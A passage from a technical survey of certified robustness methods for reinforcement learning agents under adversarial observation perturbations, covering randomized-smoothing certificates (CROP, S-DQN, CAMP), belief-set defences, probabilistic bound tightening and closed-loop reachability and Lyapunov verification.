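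CROP can certify the return in three ways. In each, the attacker can add a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε at every step, so the perturbations over H steps have a combined ℓ2 norm of up to ε√H.

The first gives a very loose lower bound on the expected return. If returns can range from −21 to 21, a total budget equal to σ lowers this bound by 33.5 points.

The second guarantee bounds a percentile of the return, such as the median. Kumar and colleagues' formula implies that, with a total attack budget equal to σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Wu and colleagues' derivation assumes the perturbations are fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the result to attackers who adapt.

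The third searches through possible games. At each state, CROP computes one radius below which only the best action is possible, another below which only the best two are possible, and so on. If these radii are 0.02 and 0.05, an attacker with ε = 0.03 can cause either of the top two actions, and the search follows both. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the return of every possible game. The bound is often tight, and for a wide range of ε it equalled the return under an actual attack. But the search requires a deterministic game, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

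Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods. RADIAL was the most certifiably robust on Freeway, and the version of SA-DQN trained with bounds was the most robust on Pong. Freeway agents could tolerate a σ of up to 1.0, but a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods on Pong. Even then, the search produced useful bounds only for a narrow range of small attacks. The certified radius in Pong rose and fell as the ball moved back and forth.

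### S-DQN: removing the noise and taking a vote

Sun and colleagues' method, S-DQN, trains a second network to remove the noise before the observation reaches the Q-network, which is already trained and stays fixed. The denoiser's loss combines the squared difference between the cleaned and original observations with the usual Q-learning error when the Q-network receives the cleaned observation. The denoiser therefore learns to preserve details that affect the choice of action, even if they occupy only a few pixels. Training the denoiser took about 12 hours.

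S-DQN also replaces CROP's averages with a vote. The agent makes 100 noisy copies of the observation, removes the noise from each, counts how often each action has the highest Q-value, and takes the action with the most votes. The formula for the certified radius is the same as CROP's, except that q₁ and q₂ are the vote shares of the top two actions. These always lie between 0 and 1, so their range doesn't need to be estimated.

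The best S-DQN agent, built on RADIAL, had an average certified radius of 0.1044 in Pong, compared with 0.0615 for the best CROP agent, built on SA-DQN. Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per decision, whereas Wu and colleagues had used 10,000, which would be slow during play. If the CROP radius was also computed from 100 copies, using 10,000 would have made it larger.

The correction for sampling error also limits S-DQN's certified radius to 1.16σ, or 0.116 in this test, even if all 100 copies vote for the same action. The best agent's average radius is already 90 percent of that limit. With 10,000 copies, the limit would rise to 2.25σ. The correction allows a 5 percent risk of error for each vote share at each decision, so a certificate covering every action in a 2,500-step game would need a stricter correction.

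A large radius also does not mean that the agent plays well. The CROP agent with a radius of 0.0615 chose stable but bad actions and lost every point in Pong, even with accurate observations. The S-DQN agent won every point.

The next table compares RADIAL with and without smoothing under two attacks, a gradient attack and the learned attack PA-AD. Both can change every pixel by up to 0.05, or 12.75 grey levels, and both take the smoothing noise into account. Attacks that ignore the noise can be much weaker. In Freeway, an ordinary gradient attack reduced the score of one S-DQN agent from 34 to 32, while the version adapted to the noise reduced it to 6.6.

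| Game and agent | Accurate observations | Gradient attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong, RADIAL with noise | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong, S-DQN built on RADIAL | 21 | 20.8 | 14 |
| Freeway, RADIAL | 32.6 | 21 | 22.8 |
| Freeway, RADIAL with noise | 22.2 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Freeway, S-DQN built on RADIAL | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 39,620 | 620 | 3,560 |
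| RoadRunner, RADIAL with noise | 13,420 | 3,180 | 7,420 |
| RoadRunner, S-DQN built on RADIAL | 39,380 | 13,020 | 11,220 |

These scores are high for perturbations more than twice as large as 5/255, a size at which earlier methods had already begun to fail in some games. But each score is an average over only five episodes, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

S-DQN's certificates for the return cover much smaller perturbations. For the full game of Pong, the best agent's certified return was 20 when the attacker could change each observation by up to 0.001 in ℓ2 norm, and 18 when the limit was 0.005. With the larger limit, the attacker can change one pixel by up to 1.3 grey levels at each step.

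For RoadRunner, the sample of games is too small to support a guarantee at the larger budgets. A limit of 0.005 per step over 2,500 steps gives a total budget of 0.25 (0.005 × √2,500), five times the σ of 0.05 used for that game. Bounding the median return at that ratio requires knowing a return that the unattacked agent would fall below only about once in 3.5 million games. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 games, too few to put a lower bound on that return with 95 percent confidence.

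### CAMP: widening the gap between the top two actions

S-DQN leaves the Q-network unchanged, whereas *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to improve its certified return. The certified return cannot be used directly as a training loss because it is computed by counting the results of thousands of games, and counts have no useful gradient. CAMP instead increases the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in a noisy state. An attacker needs a larger perturbation to reverse a larger gap.

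The penalty for a noisy observation is

λ × max{0, η − [Q(best action) − Q(second-best action)]}

where η is the desired gap and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the two Q-values are 0.6 and 0.5 and η is 0.3, the penalty is 0.2λ.

Adding this penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss inflates the Q-values and makes training unstable. CAMP avoids this by training two networks. A reference network learns from rewards by Q-learning, using noisy observations. The main network, which will later play, learns to match the reference network's action preferences while keeping a gap between its own top two Q-values. The penalty applies only when the reference network also rates the main network's best action at least as high as its second-best, so training should not make the agent more confident in a mistake. The total loss is the sum of the reference network's Q-learning error, the gap penalty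 and the difference between the two networks' action preferences.

Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with ordinary training on noisy observations, certifying each agent with Kumar and colleagues' method using 10,000 noisy games. The largest improvement was in cartpole with five frames of observation and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also did clearly better on a highway driving task at every noise level. On Atari games, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the gains were smaller and appeared mainly at budgets of about 0.04 to 0.25 for Pong, 0.15 to 0.4 for Freeway and 0 to 0.3 for BankHeist.

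Better training can raise the certified return only up to a limit. Even an agent that earned cartpole's full reward of 200 in all 10,000 noisy games with σ = 0.4 would have a certified return of about 197 at a budget of 0.4, 175 at 0.8 and 148 at 1.0.

CAMP also leaves some decisions unsafe. Over 10,000 cartpole games, the smallest gap between the top two Q-values was zero with ordinary training and never more than 0.0002 with CAMP. The return can still be certified despite such near-ties, since they may be harmless or rare. Training with CAMP took about twice as long as usual on most tasks, for example 28 hours instead of 13 for Pong on an Nvidia H100.

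### Risk-averse training

When τ/σ is large, the guarantee depends mostly on the agent's worst games. At a ratio of 2, for example, the median return under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 2nd percentile of returns without an attack. An agent that avoids very bad games may therefore have a better certificate than one with a higher average return.

This may be why risk-averse training helped in the work by Li and colleagues on risk-sensitive certificates. They measure an agent's performance by

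(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)]

where E stands for the expected value and β is negative for a risk-averse agent. For β near zero, this is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so unpredictable results lower the score. Suppose an agent earns 1 in 90 percent of games and 0 in the rest. Its average return is 0.9, but its score is 0.84 with β = −1 and 0.45 with β = −5.

To certify this score, they extend *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average return directly by optimisation instead of going through the thresholds one by one. The attacker can change the probabilities of different games only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues replace the set of distributions the attacker could cause with a larger but simpler set, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the original. Finding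 the worst distribution in this set is a convex problem, so a solver can find its true minimum. The resulting lower bound is valid but may be loose, because the set is larger than necessary.

Agents trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially when the attacker's budget was large. They did so even when the certificate was for average return. With either kind of certificate, the bounds fell once the agents became too cautious, so the best β for training may differ from the β used in the evaluation.

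### Converting the budgets

A radius of 0.1 can describe very different attacks in these papers. The table shows what each certificate guarantees and how it measures the attack.

| Certificate | What it guarantees | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN and RADIAL | The action in one state | Every pixel by up to 1/255 |
| CROP and S-DQN, for actions | The action in one state | An ℓ2 length at that step |
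| CROP and S-DQN, for returns | Mainly a percentile of the return | An ℓ2 length at each step |
| Kumar and colleagues; CAMP | The expected return | An ℓ2 length for the whole episode |
| Li and colleagues | The risk-adjusted return | An ℓp length for the whole episode, for any finite p of at least 1 |

Changing every input of a four-frame Pong observation by one grey level (1/255) produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 168/255, or about 0.66. S-DQN's certified radius is only 0.1044, so its certificate does not guarantee that the action stays the same under this change. It does cover a change of 26 grey levels in a single pixel, which the SA-DQN and RADIAL certificates do not, so neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

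A budget for a whole episode has to cover every step. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can alter each frame only once, when it first appears. A change of one grey level in all 7,056 pixels of a new frame has a length of 84/255, or 0.33. Over a 100-step round of Pong, this adds up to 0.33 × √100 = 3.3, and over 2,500 steps to 16.5. Even an agent that won all 10,000 noisy games would need a σ of nearly 1 to be guaranteed to win half of its 100-step rounds under such an attack. That σ is almost the full difference between a black pixel and a white one. CAMP's Atari agents used a σ of 0.05 or 0.1.

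The budgets are also small in tasks with few inputs. The attack in CARRL's cartpole test changed each of the four inputs by 0.075 at every step, giving an ℓ2 norm of 0.15 per step and 2.1 over 200 steps. The total is more than twice the largest budget at which CAMP doubled the certified return. CARRL restored the full reward in that test but did not certify the return.

A persistent sensor error is even more of a problem. In the collision-avoidance task, an error of 0.5 metres along both axes has a length of 0.71 metres. If the vehicle makes ten decisions per second for 7 seconds, the errors across all 70 readings have a combined Euclidean norm of 5.9 metres. The formula would then require noise with a standard deviation of 5.9 metres to guarantee a success rate of even 61 percent, given a 90 percent success rate under noise alone. With that much noise, a single reading would contain almost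 no information about the other agent's position.

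## Belief sets and probabilistic bounds

An agent with exact bounds can still be too cautious, as CARRL was in Pong, if its perturbation set includes states that cannot occur or almost never do. To avoid this, the agent can use its earlier observations to rule out some states, or it can accept a small, stated chance that its guarantee is wrong.

### Shrinking the set with past observations

CARRL ignores earlier observations, even though they can narrow the range of possible states. Suppose a sensor measures the distance to another agent to within 0.5 metres, and the distance can change by at most 0.1 metres between readings. The first reading is 3.0 metres, so the true distance is between 2.5 and 3.5. By the next reading, it must be between 2.4 and 3.6. That reading is 3.6, which on its own would allow anything from 3.1 to 4.1, but only distances from 3.1 to 3.6 fit both readings.

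| Time | Reading | Possible distances from this reading alone | Possible distances using the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 3.0 m | 2.5 to 3.5 m | 2.5 to 3.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.6 m | 3.1 to 4.1 m | 3.1 to 3.6 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.9 m | 2.4 to 3.4 m | 3.0 to 3.4 m |

If driving straight is dangerous only when the other agent is closer than 2.8 metres, an agent that assumes the worst case would turn if it used only the third reading, but can safely go straight if it also uses the earlier ones. The final range is equivalent to a reading of 3.2 metres with a radius of 0.2, so CARRL could compute its usual bounds for that range, and they would be tighter.

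Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the general rule. The agent keeps a belief set M of possible states. After taking action a and receiving a new observation, it updates the set:

new M = (states reachable from M by action a) ∩ (states within ε of the new observation)

It then takes the action with the best worst case over M. If ε and the model of movement are correct, the true state is always in M, so an empty M means at least one of them is wrong. M is never larger than the ordinary perturbation set, so no action's worst case is lower than it would be over that set.

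The belief set shrinks most when the errors vary. If the true distance stays at 3.0 metres and the sensor always reads 3.5, the possible distances remain 3.0 to 4.0 no matter how many readings arrive. An attacker can deliberately produce the same constant error. Sun and Zheng leave open how much damage an attacker could do by manipulating the agent's belief.

### Pessimistic Q-learning with a learned belief

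CARRL applies the worst-case rule only after training, whereas Sun and Zheng also use it during training. A simulated attacker chooses the observation that leads the agent to the least valuable action. If the agent earns r and reaches state s′, the training target is

r + γ × Q(s′, the action the agent chooses under attack)

Unlike CARRL's, these Q-values therefore allow for later attacks and for the agent's own caution.

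Computing the exact belief set is impractical when a state has many continuous inputs, so Sun and Zheng approximate it in two ways. BP-DQN is for tasks with few inputs and uses a recurrent network to turn past observations and actions into 30 guesses of the current state. The agent takes the worst case over these guesses. DP-DQN is for images and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to make four cleaned versions of the current observation. It can do this without the history because most altered frames could never occur in the game. For example, a white bar in Pong always has a brightness of 236, but an attack of 15 grey levels gives its pixels values from 221 to 251.

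Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN on a 10-by-10 map with walls, where the agent moves 0.5 units at a time. Finding gold adds 200 points, hitting a bomb subtracts 50 and each step subtracts 1. The table shows average scores over ten games under attacks of size 0.5, the length of one move.

| Agent | No attack | Gradient attack | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
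| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| WocaR | −63 | −63 | −63 | −63 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

The sample is small, and BP-DQN's scores under MinBest had a standard deviation of 114. Still, the differences are large, and another test suggests that the smaller set matters. When the trained BP-DQN agent took the worst case over random states from the full perturbation set, its score under the gradient attack fell from 176 to −71. An ordinary Q-network that acted on a single guess of the state scored 46. The drop to −71 may exaggerate the benefit of the smaller set, because Sun and Zheng did not retrain the agent for the full set.

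In the Atari tests, the radius was 15/255, three times the largest in Li and colleagues' comparison. Under PA-AD, DP-DQN scored 19.3 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway. RADIAL scored −19 in Pong and 21.6 in Freeway, where an agent can earn about 21 by always moving forward. Cleaning the image accounts for most of the improvement in Pong, since an ordinary Q-network with the diffusion model scored 18.8. Sun and Zheng present DP-DQN as independent of the attack's size. They used one policy for every radius but ran 10 cleaning steps for the smaller attacks and 30 for the largest.

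The cleaning slows DP-DQN to 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. At the slower rate, a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second would travel 15 centimetres between decisions. A faster diffusion model raised DP-DQN's rate to 93 frames per second. BP-DQN made 192 decisions per second on the map, about a third of SA-DQN's rate, and took about nine hours to train instead of three.

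BP-DQN also depends on accurate observations during training. When Sun and Zheng trained its policy under attack, without access to the true states, its score under the large gradient attack fell from 176 to 56.

Neither learned version has a guarantee, since the true state may not be among the 30 guesses or the four cleaned images. Sun and Zheng do prove a theorem, but for a simpler algorithm that stores its Q-values in a table and uses the full perturbation set. It limits the loss compared with the best policy without an attack:

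loss ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² × Δ

where Δ is proportional to ε and depends on how quickly rewards and movements change from one state to another. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of Δ is 19,900. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and change by only 0.01 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.5, the limit is at least 197, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

Verifying the recurrent network directly would also be difficult. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists policies with memory as an open problem, because verification requires knowing which internal states a real history can produce. Standard methods also include states that no real history can produce, so their bounds are again too conservative.

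### Averaging over likely attacks

Some of the remaining states may be unlikely because an attacker would have had little reason to produce the observation from them. Belaire and colleagues therefore replace the worst case with a weighted average. Their objective, adversarial counterfactual error, is the difference between a policy's value without an attack and its value under attack. As a practical substitute, the agent learns to keep a running sum of these differences small:

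(reward in the observed state) − (average reward over the states that may lie behind it)

It maximises its ordinary reward at the same time. A single bad state has much less influence here than in Belaire's earlier regret-based method, which used the lowest reward.

A3B, the better of their two weighting rules, scores each possible state by how useful the observation would have been to an attacker there. The score is the change the observation causes in the agent's action probabilities, divided by the largest change a strong attack could cause from the same state. Suppose one state scores 0.9 and another scores 0.1. Their weights are proportional to e^0.9 and e^0.1, which gives 69 and 31 percent. An action that earns 0 in the first state and 1 in the second then has a weighted average of 0.31 and a worst case of 0.

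The average can mask a single disastrous state. If the strong attack is in fact the strongest, the scores lie between 0 and 1, so no state can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. One disastrous state among 100 sampled states then has at most 2.7 percent of the total weight.

The approach nevertheless did well in tests. On highway driving, A3B scored 23.8 with accurate observations and 22.6 under the gradient attack that had halved CARRL's score. In Pong, A3B won every point with and without the attack. The PA-AD attack did more damage, lowering A3B's score on a simulated four-legged robot from 5,580 to 3,205. Protected, a method that adapts to its attacker over hundreds of test episodes, scored higher than A3B on three of four robots under PA-AD, but a vehicle cannot safely fail hundreds of times while it adapts.

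Belaire and colleagues prove that their substitute for the true loss differs from it by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ measures how much the attack can change the probabilities of the next observation. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 99KΞ, which is informative only if Ξ is below about 1 percent. The theorem does not certify single decisions.

### PT-LiRPA: sampling the ranges inside the network

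Another option keeps the whole perturbation set but allows a small chance that the bound is wrong. Sound methods tend to overestimate the range from l to u at each ReLU's input, especially in later layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates the ranges by sampling. Its method, PT-LiRPA, passes random states from the set through the network and records the lowest and highest input at each ReLU. CROWN or a similar program then uses these values as l and u.

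They illustrate it on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Intervals bound the input of one second-layer unit between −36 and 28, but its true maximum is 22. The highest value among 10,000 samples was about 21.9, which is much closer but slightly too low, so the resulting bound is not strictly sound. The table shows the effect on the lower bound of the network's output.

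| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 |
| CROWN | −42 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges | −34.4 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges and a safety margin | −34.9 |
| True minimum | −33 |

Without the margin, the guarantee covers most of the set but not all of it. If n random states all give a unit inputs above some value, one can be confident that few other states give it a lower one. The chance that at least a fraction R of the set lies above the lowest sampled value is at least

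1 − Rⁿ

With 4,603 samples, one can be 99 percent confident that this holds for 99.9 percent of the set. But it has to hold for every unit at once. With 1,000 units and 350,000 samples for each, the paper's formula leaves up to 3.3 percent of the set uncovered at the same confidence. The formula also doesn't limit how far the uncovered states fall outside the sampled ranges.

The safety margin is meant to extend the guarantee to every state. It comes from extreme value theory, which uses the most extreme values in a sample to estimate how much further the true extreme may lie. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values, the margin is

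(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

where p is the accepted risk and a describes how quickly the values thin out towards the minimum. The guarantee depends on the extremes following a particular statistical pattern. ReLU networks don't meet the usual condition for this because of their kinks, so Marzari and colleagues suggest splitting the undecided units first.

The risks also add up across units, and the total can be as high as 2mp for m units. A network of 1,000 units therefore needs p = 0.000005 for 99 percent confidence. The paper reports an average margin of about 8 percent of the lowest sampled value, but this is for p = 0.01 at each unit. At p = 0.000005, the formula gives a margin about 2,000 times as large. The reported margin is thus hard to reconcile with the 99 percent confidence the paper states for whole networks.

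For one image, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range of each of an MNIST classifier's ten outputs, and PT-LiRPA's bounds contained all ten ranges. For one output, PT-LiRPA's lower bound was 0.28 below the true minimum, while α-CROWN's was 0.56 below.

### Certified radii and running times

The next table shows the average certified ℓ∞ radius over ten images per network, with the total time in brackets. PT-LiRPA's radii hold with a stated confidence of at least 99 percent, while CROWN's hold with certainty.

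| Network | CROWN | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.036 (36 s) | 0.056 (47 s) |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.031 (38 s) | 0.067 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0024 (26 s) | 0.0087 (82 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0020 (21 s) | 0.0047 (74 s) |

The sampling took less than half a second per network on a graphics processor. Most of the extra time went into searching larger radii. The advantage over newer sound methods was smaller, but at least a factor of 1.5 on the one network tested. Randomised smoothing, which also accepts a 1 percent risk, did better than PT-LiRPA on the last network, with a radius of 0.0063.

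Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN. For one ACAS Xu safety property, α,β-CROWN gave the same 45 answers with and without it, but the time fell from 26 to 16 seconds. On 24 large image problems, adding PT-LiRPA raised the number judged safe from 15 to 21 and cut the time from 1,430 to 426 seconds.

A 1 percent risk of error per bound is high for an agent, which needs many of them. A vehicle that chooses among 11 headings ten times a second needs 770 bounds in 7 seconds. For 99 percent confidence that all of them hold, the risk per bound can be only about 0.0013 percent.

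### Mapping the unsafe states

Sampling saves even more time when the task is to map all the states in which a network acts unsafely (the preimage of the unsafe actions). The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares four methods on VCAS, a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend.

| Method | Share of unsafe states found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
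| PREMAP, a sound approximation | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe, probabilistic | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe, probabilistic | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe is about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. Accepting an incomplete map makes the computation nearly 500 times faster, and accepting some error makes it a further 43 times faster. On the larger task of flying an aircraft back into formation, RF-ProVe found 90 percent of the unsafe region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP took ten times as long to find a smaller share.

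*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes RF-ProVe, which samples states, labels each as safe or unsafe, and grows decision trees that divide the region into boxes. If a box seems entirely unsafe, RF-ProVe draws new samples from it and keeps the box only if they are all unsafe. A box that is less than 99.5 percent unsafe has less than a 0.1 percent chance of passing this test with 1,379 samples.

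The 0.06 percent error consists of safe states that RF-ProVe marks as unsafe, which would only make an agent slightly too cautious. Leaving unsafe states off the map is more dangerous, and PREMAP misses about as many as RF-ProVe. An agent that treats every unmarked state as safe would be at risk with either method. If the map showed safe states instead, PREMAP's map would contain no unsafe states, while RF-ProVe's might contain a few.

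### Sensor noise and deliberate attacks

Sampling can miss the rare states that an attacker looks for. Suppose a unit adds up 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and each can vary by up to ε in either direction. The true minimum is 784ε below the centre. In random samples the changes mostly cancel, so the lowest sum among 350,000 samples is only about 75ε below the centre. An attacker can reach the true minimum by lowering every input by ε.

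PT-LiRPA is less vulnerable than this suggests, because it uses sampling only to estimate the ranges inside the network. CROWN still minimises the final linear bound over the whole set, including its corners. The program also runs a gradient attack before it attempts a proof. But a failed attack does not prove robustness, and a range that is too narrow can still make the bound wrong.

Marzari and colleagues reply that exact verifiers give the same verdict for one isolated bad input as for a large unsafe region. They offer PT-LiRPA as a complement to sound methods, for problems those methods cannot settle.

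This reply is much stronger for sensor noise than for an attack. If 0.1 percent of the set is unsafe and the true state is equally likely to be anywhere in it, an agent that makes 70 independent decisions has a 6.8 percent chance of meeting an unsafe state. But an attacker who can find the unsafe part may cause a failure at the first decision. Some natural errors also behave more like an attack. A miscalibrated sensor, for example, repeats the same error at every step, so a rare failure can become persistent.

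A worst-case guarantee covers only attacks inside the chosen set. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to create realistic false images outside the usual norm limits, and these images greatly reduced rewards in several environments. They could also weaken DP-DQN's defence, which relies on altered frames looking unnatural. However, according to the paper, existing attacks on images can achieve only two of three aims: changing the image's meaning, fitting the earlier observations and remaining faithful to the trajectory. An agent that checks its history may therefore still detect some of these attacks.

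If the size of the error is unknown, an engineer can ask how much error the agent tolerates. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show that this tolerance can differ greatly between inputs. Their simulated one-legged robot earned a reward of about 3,548 with accurate observations. A constant error of 0.4 in its torso angle made almost no difference, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut the reward to 415. Chen and colleagues estimate a separate radius for each input in each state, making the uncertainty set as large as possible while limiting the loss of reward. The calculation relies on approximations and describes a policy's sensitivity, so the resulting set is not a certificate.

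## Certificates for the closed loop

CARRL's certificate limits the loss from a single decision. But each action changes the state in which the agent makes its next decision, so small errors can add up. In the collision-avoidance task, a sensor error that shifts every choice by one heading, or 6 degrees, may do almost no harm at any single step but can turn the vehicle 60 degrees off course after ten. Marzari and colleagues therefore distinguish step-wise verification, which examines one choice at a time, from multi-step verification, which examines the policy and its environment together as a combined system called the closed loop.

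One way to certify a closed loop is to follow the set of possible states forward in time. Another is to prove that the system can never leave some region. Both have produced guarantees over much larger regions than CARRL's perturbation sets. But these guarantees cover regions of true states, and they usually assume that the controller observes the state exactly or almost exactly.

### A shrinking set that seems to grow

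Suppose a vehicle is x metres from its target, and at each step a controller moves it by u metres:

next x = x + u, with u = −x/2

The controller is a small network that computes −x/2 as −ReLU(x)/2 + ReLU(−x)/2. The vehicle halves its distance from 0 at every step, so if x starts between −r and r, it is between −r/2 and r/2 after one step.

A simple analysis bounds the controller first and the movement second. Its bound on u, from −r/2 to r/2, is exact. Adding this range to the range of x gives a next x between −1.5r and 1.5r. To reach 1.5r, the vehicle would have to be at r and move further away by r/2, but at r the controller moves it back by r/2. Because the analysis does not account for how movement depends on position, its set becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step.

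Fast-Lin's parallel lines keep the connection. For this network, they give

−x/2 − r/4 ≤ u ≤ −x/2 + r/4

Adding x to all three parts puts the next x between x/2 − r/4 and x/2 + r/4, so it is at most 0.75r from the target. The table shows both methods starting from a radius of 1 metre.

| Steps | True radius | Controller and movement bounded together | Bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
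| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 58 |

The joint bound also loosens relative to the true range. After ten steps it is 58 times as wide, but it still proves that the vehicle is within 6 centimetres of its target. The joint set shrinks only because the relaxation's slack, r/4, is smaller than the r/2 by which the controller reduces the distance. If the slack were more than r/2, the joint set would grow too. Splitting the starting set at 0 fixes each ReLU as active or inactive on each half, which makes the joint bound exact at every step.

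### Following the set forward

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, turned this idea into a general method, Reach-LP, for systems of the form

next x = Ax + Bu + c + ω

Here x lists the state variables, u contains the network's outputs, ω is an unpredictable disturbance, and A, B and c are known. The network observes the state with sensor noise. The noise and the disturbance must have known limits, but the method does not need their probabilities.

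At each step, CROWN bounds each control above and below by linear functions of the observation. To find the highest possible value of a state variable, Reach-LP uses the upper bound for each control that raises the variable and the lower bound for each control that reduces it. Substituting these bounds into the dynamics equation gives a linear function of the current state, and Reach-LP computes its maximum over a box with the same kind of formula that CARRL uses. The upper and lower limits on the state variables form a box that contains all possible next states, and Reach-LP repeats the calculation from that box.

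The main test was a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets once per second. Its state consists of position and velocity. The network had two layers of five units. The table gives the results for five steps. The error is the area of the certified box divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

| Method | Controller and dynamics | Cells | Time | Error |
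|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Separate | 1 | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Intervals with guided splitting | Separate | Varies | 0.89 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | Together | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | Together | 16 | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, a semidefinite method | Together | 1 | 43 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | Together | 16 | 670 s | 12 |

Bounding the controller and dynamics together reduced the error by a factor of about 400, and splitting the starting set into 16 cells reduced it by another factor of 47. With 16 cells, Reach-LP gave tighter bounds than the unsplit semidefinite method and ran about 160 times faster. An error of 34 still means a box with 35 times the necessary area, or about six times the necessary width in each direction.

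Everett and colleagues also followed a drone with six state variables for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds of computation. One version allowed sensor errors of up to 0.001 in each variable and disturbances of up to 0.005. A model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables, took about 25 seconds. A single pass can therefore handle many variables, but splitting becomes impractical because each variable multiplies the number of cells. Four slices along each of the drone's six variables would make 4,096 cells, which would take seven and a half minutes at 0.11 seconds each.

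Every method's bounds became looser as the number of steps increased. Everett and colleagues list this accumulated looseness as an open problem and suggest bounding several steps at once instead of one after another. Their equation for the dynamics is also linear apart from the network. They extended the method to polynomial dynamics, but with looser bounds.

### Working back from a collision

A forward set can be too coarse to prove safety even when every trajectory is safe. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, one box around all its possible positions also contains the obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) instead starts from the obstacle and computes the states from which the robot might hit it under its controller. Any state outside this set is safe for the number of steps considered.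 The method certified collision avoidance for a ground robot in a case where forward reachability failed.

The errors still carry over from step to step. To find the states two steps before a collision, the method needs bounds on the controller that hold everywhere in the set one step before it. Splitting the two-step set into cells doesn't tighten these bounds, so adding cells eventually stops helping. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) also splits the obstacle, which keeps all the sets small. For the same computing time, splitting both gave nearly ten times less error than splitting either one alone.

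Their analysis assumes that the controller observes the true state. If a vehicle's position were uncertain, checking that its whole perturbation set lies outside the unsafe set would therefore not be enough, because the controller would act on a false reading and the analysis covers only the actions it takes when the reading is true.

### Proving a condition once

Lyapunov certificates avoid the growing sets by proving a condition on a single step. The condition uses a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that plays the part of a distance still to go. The system must reduce it at every step:

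V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state)

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10 percent per step, so after 44 steps it is below 1 percent of its initial value. If the condition holds wherever V is below some level ρ, a system that starts with V below ρ stays in that region and approaches the goal. A region that the system cannot leave is called invariant. An invariance certificate proves only that the system stays inside the region, which is enough to rule out collisions if the region contains none.

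The same argument applies at every step, so the horizon no longer matters. A verifier has to check one inequality over a single region, which may be large.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN for this check. Most verifiers work on boxes, while the region where V is below ρ can have any shape. The condition therefore covers a whole box of states and requires that, for each state, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases by the required amount and the next state is still in the box. α,β-CROWN computes lower bounds for both parts and splits the box until every cell passes. A search over ρ then finds the largest level it can verify.

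Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then certified the largest region of the form V < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example where V is the squared distance to the goal and every step shortens that distance by 10 percent. In a square with sides of length 2, the earlier approach certifies a disc of area 3.14, while theirs certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference grows with the number of variables. In six dimensions, the ball would have a volume of 5.2 and the box 64.

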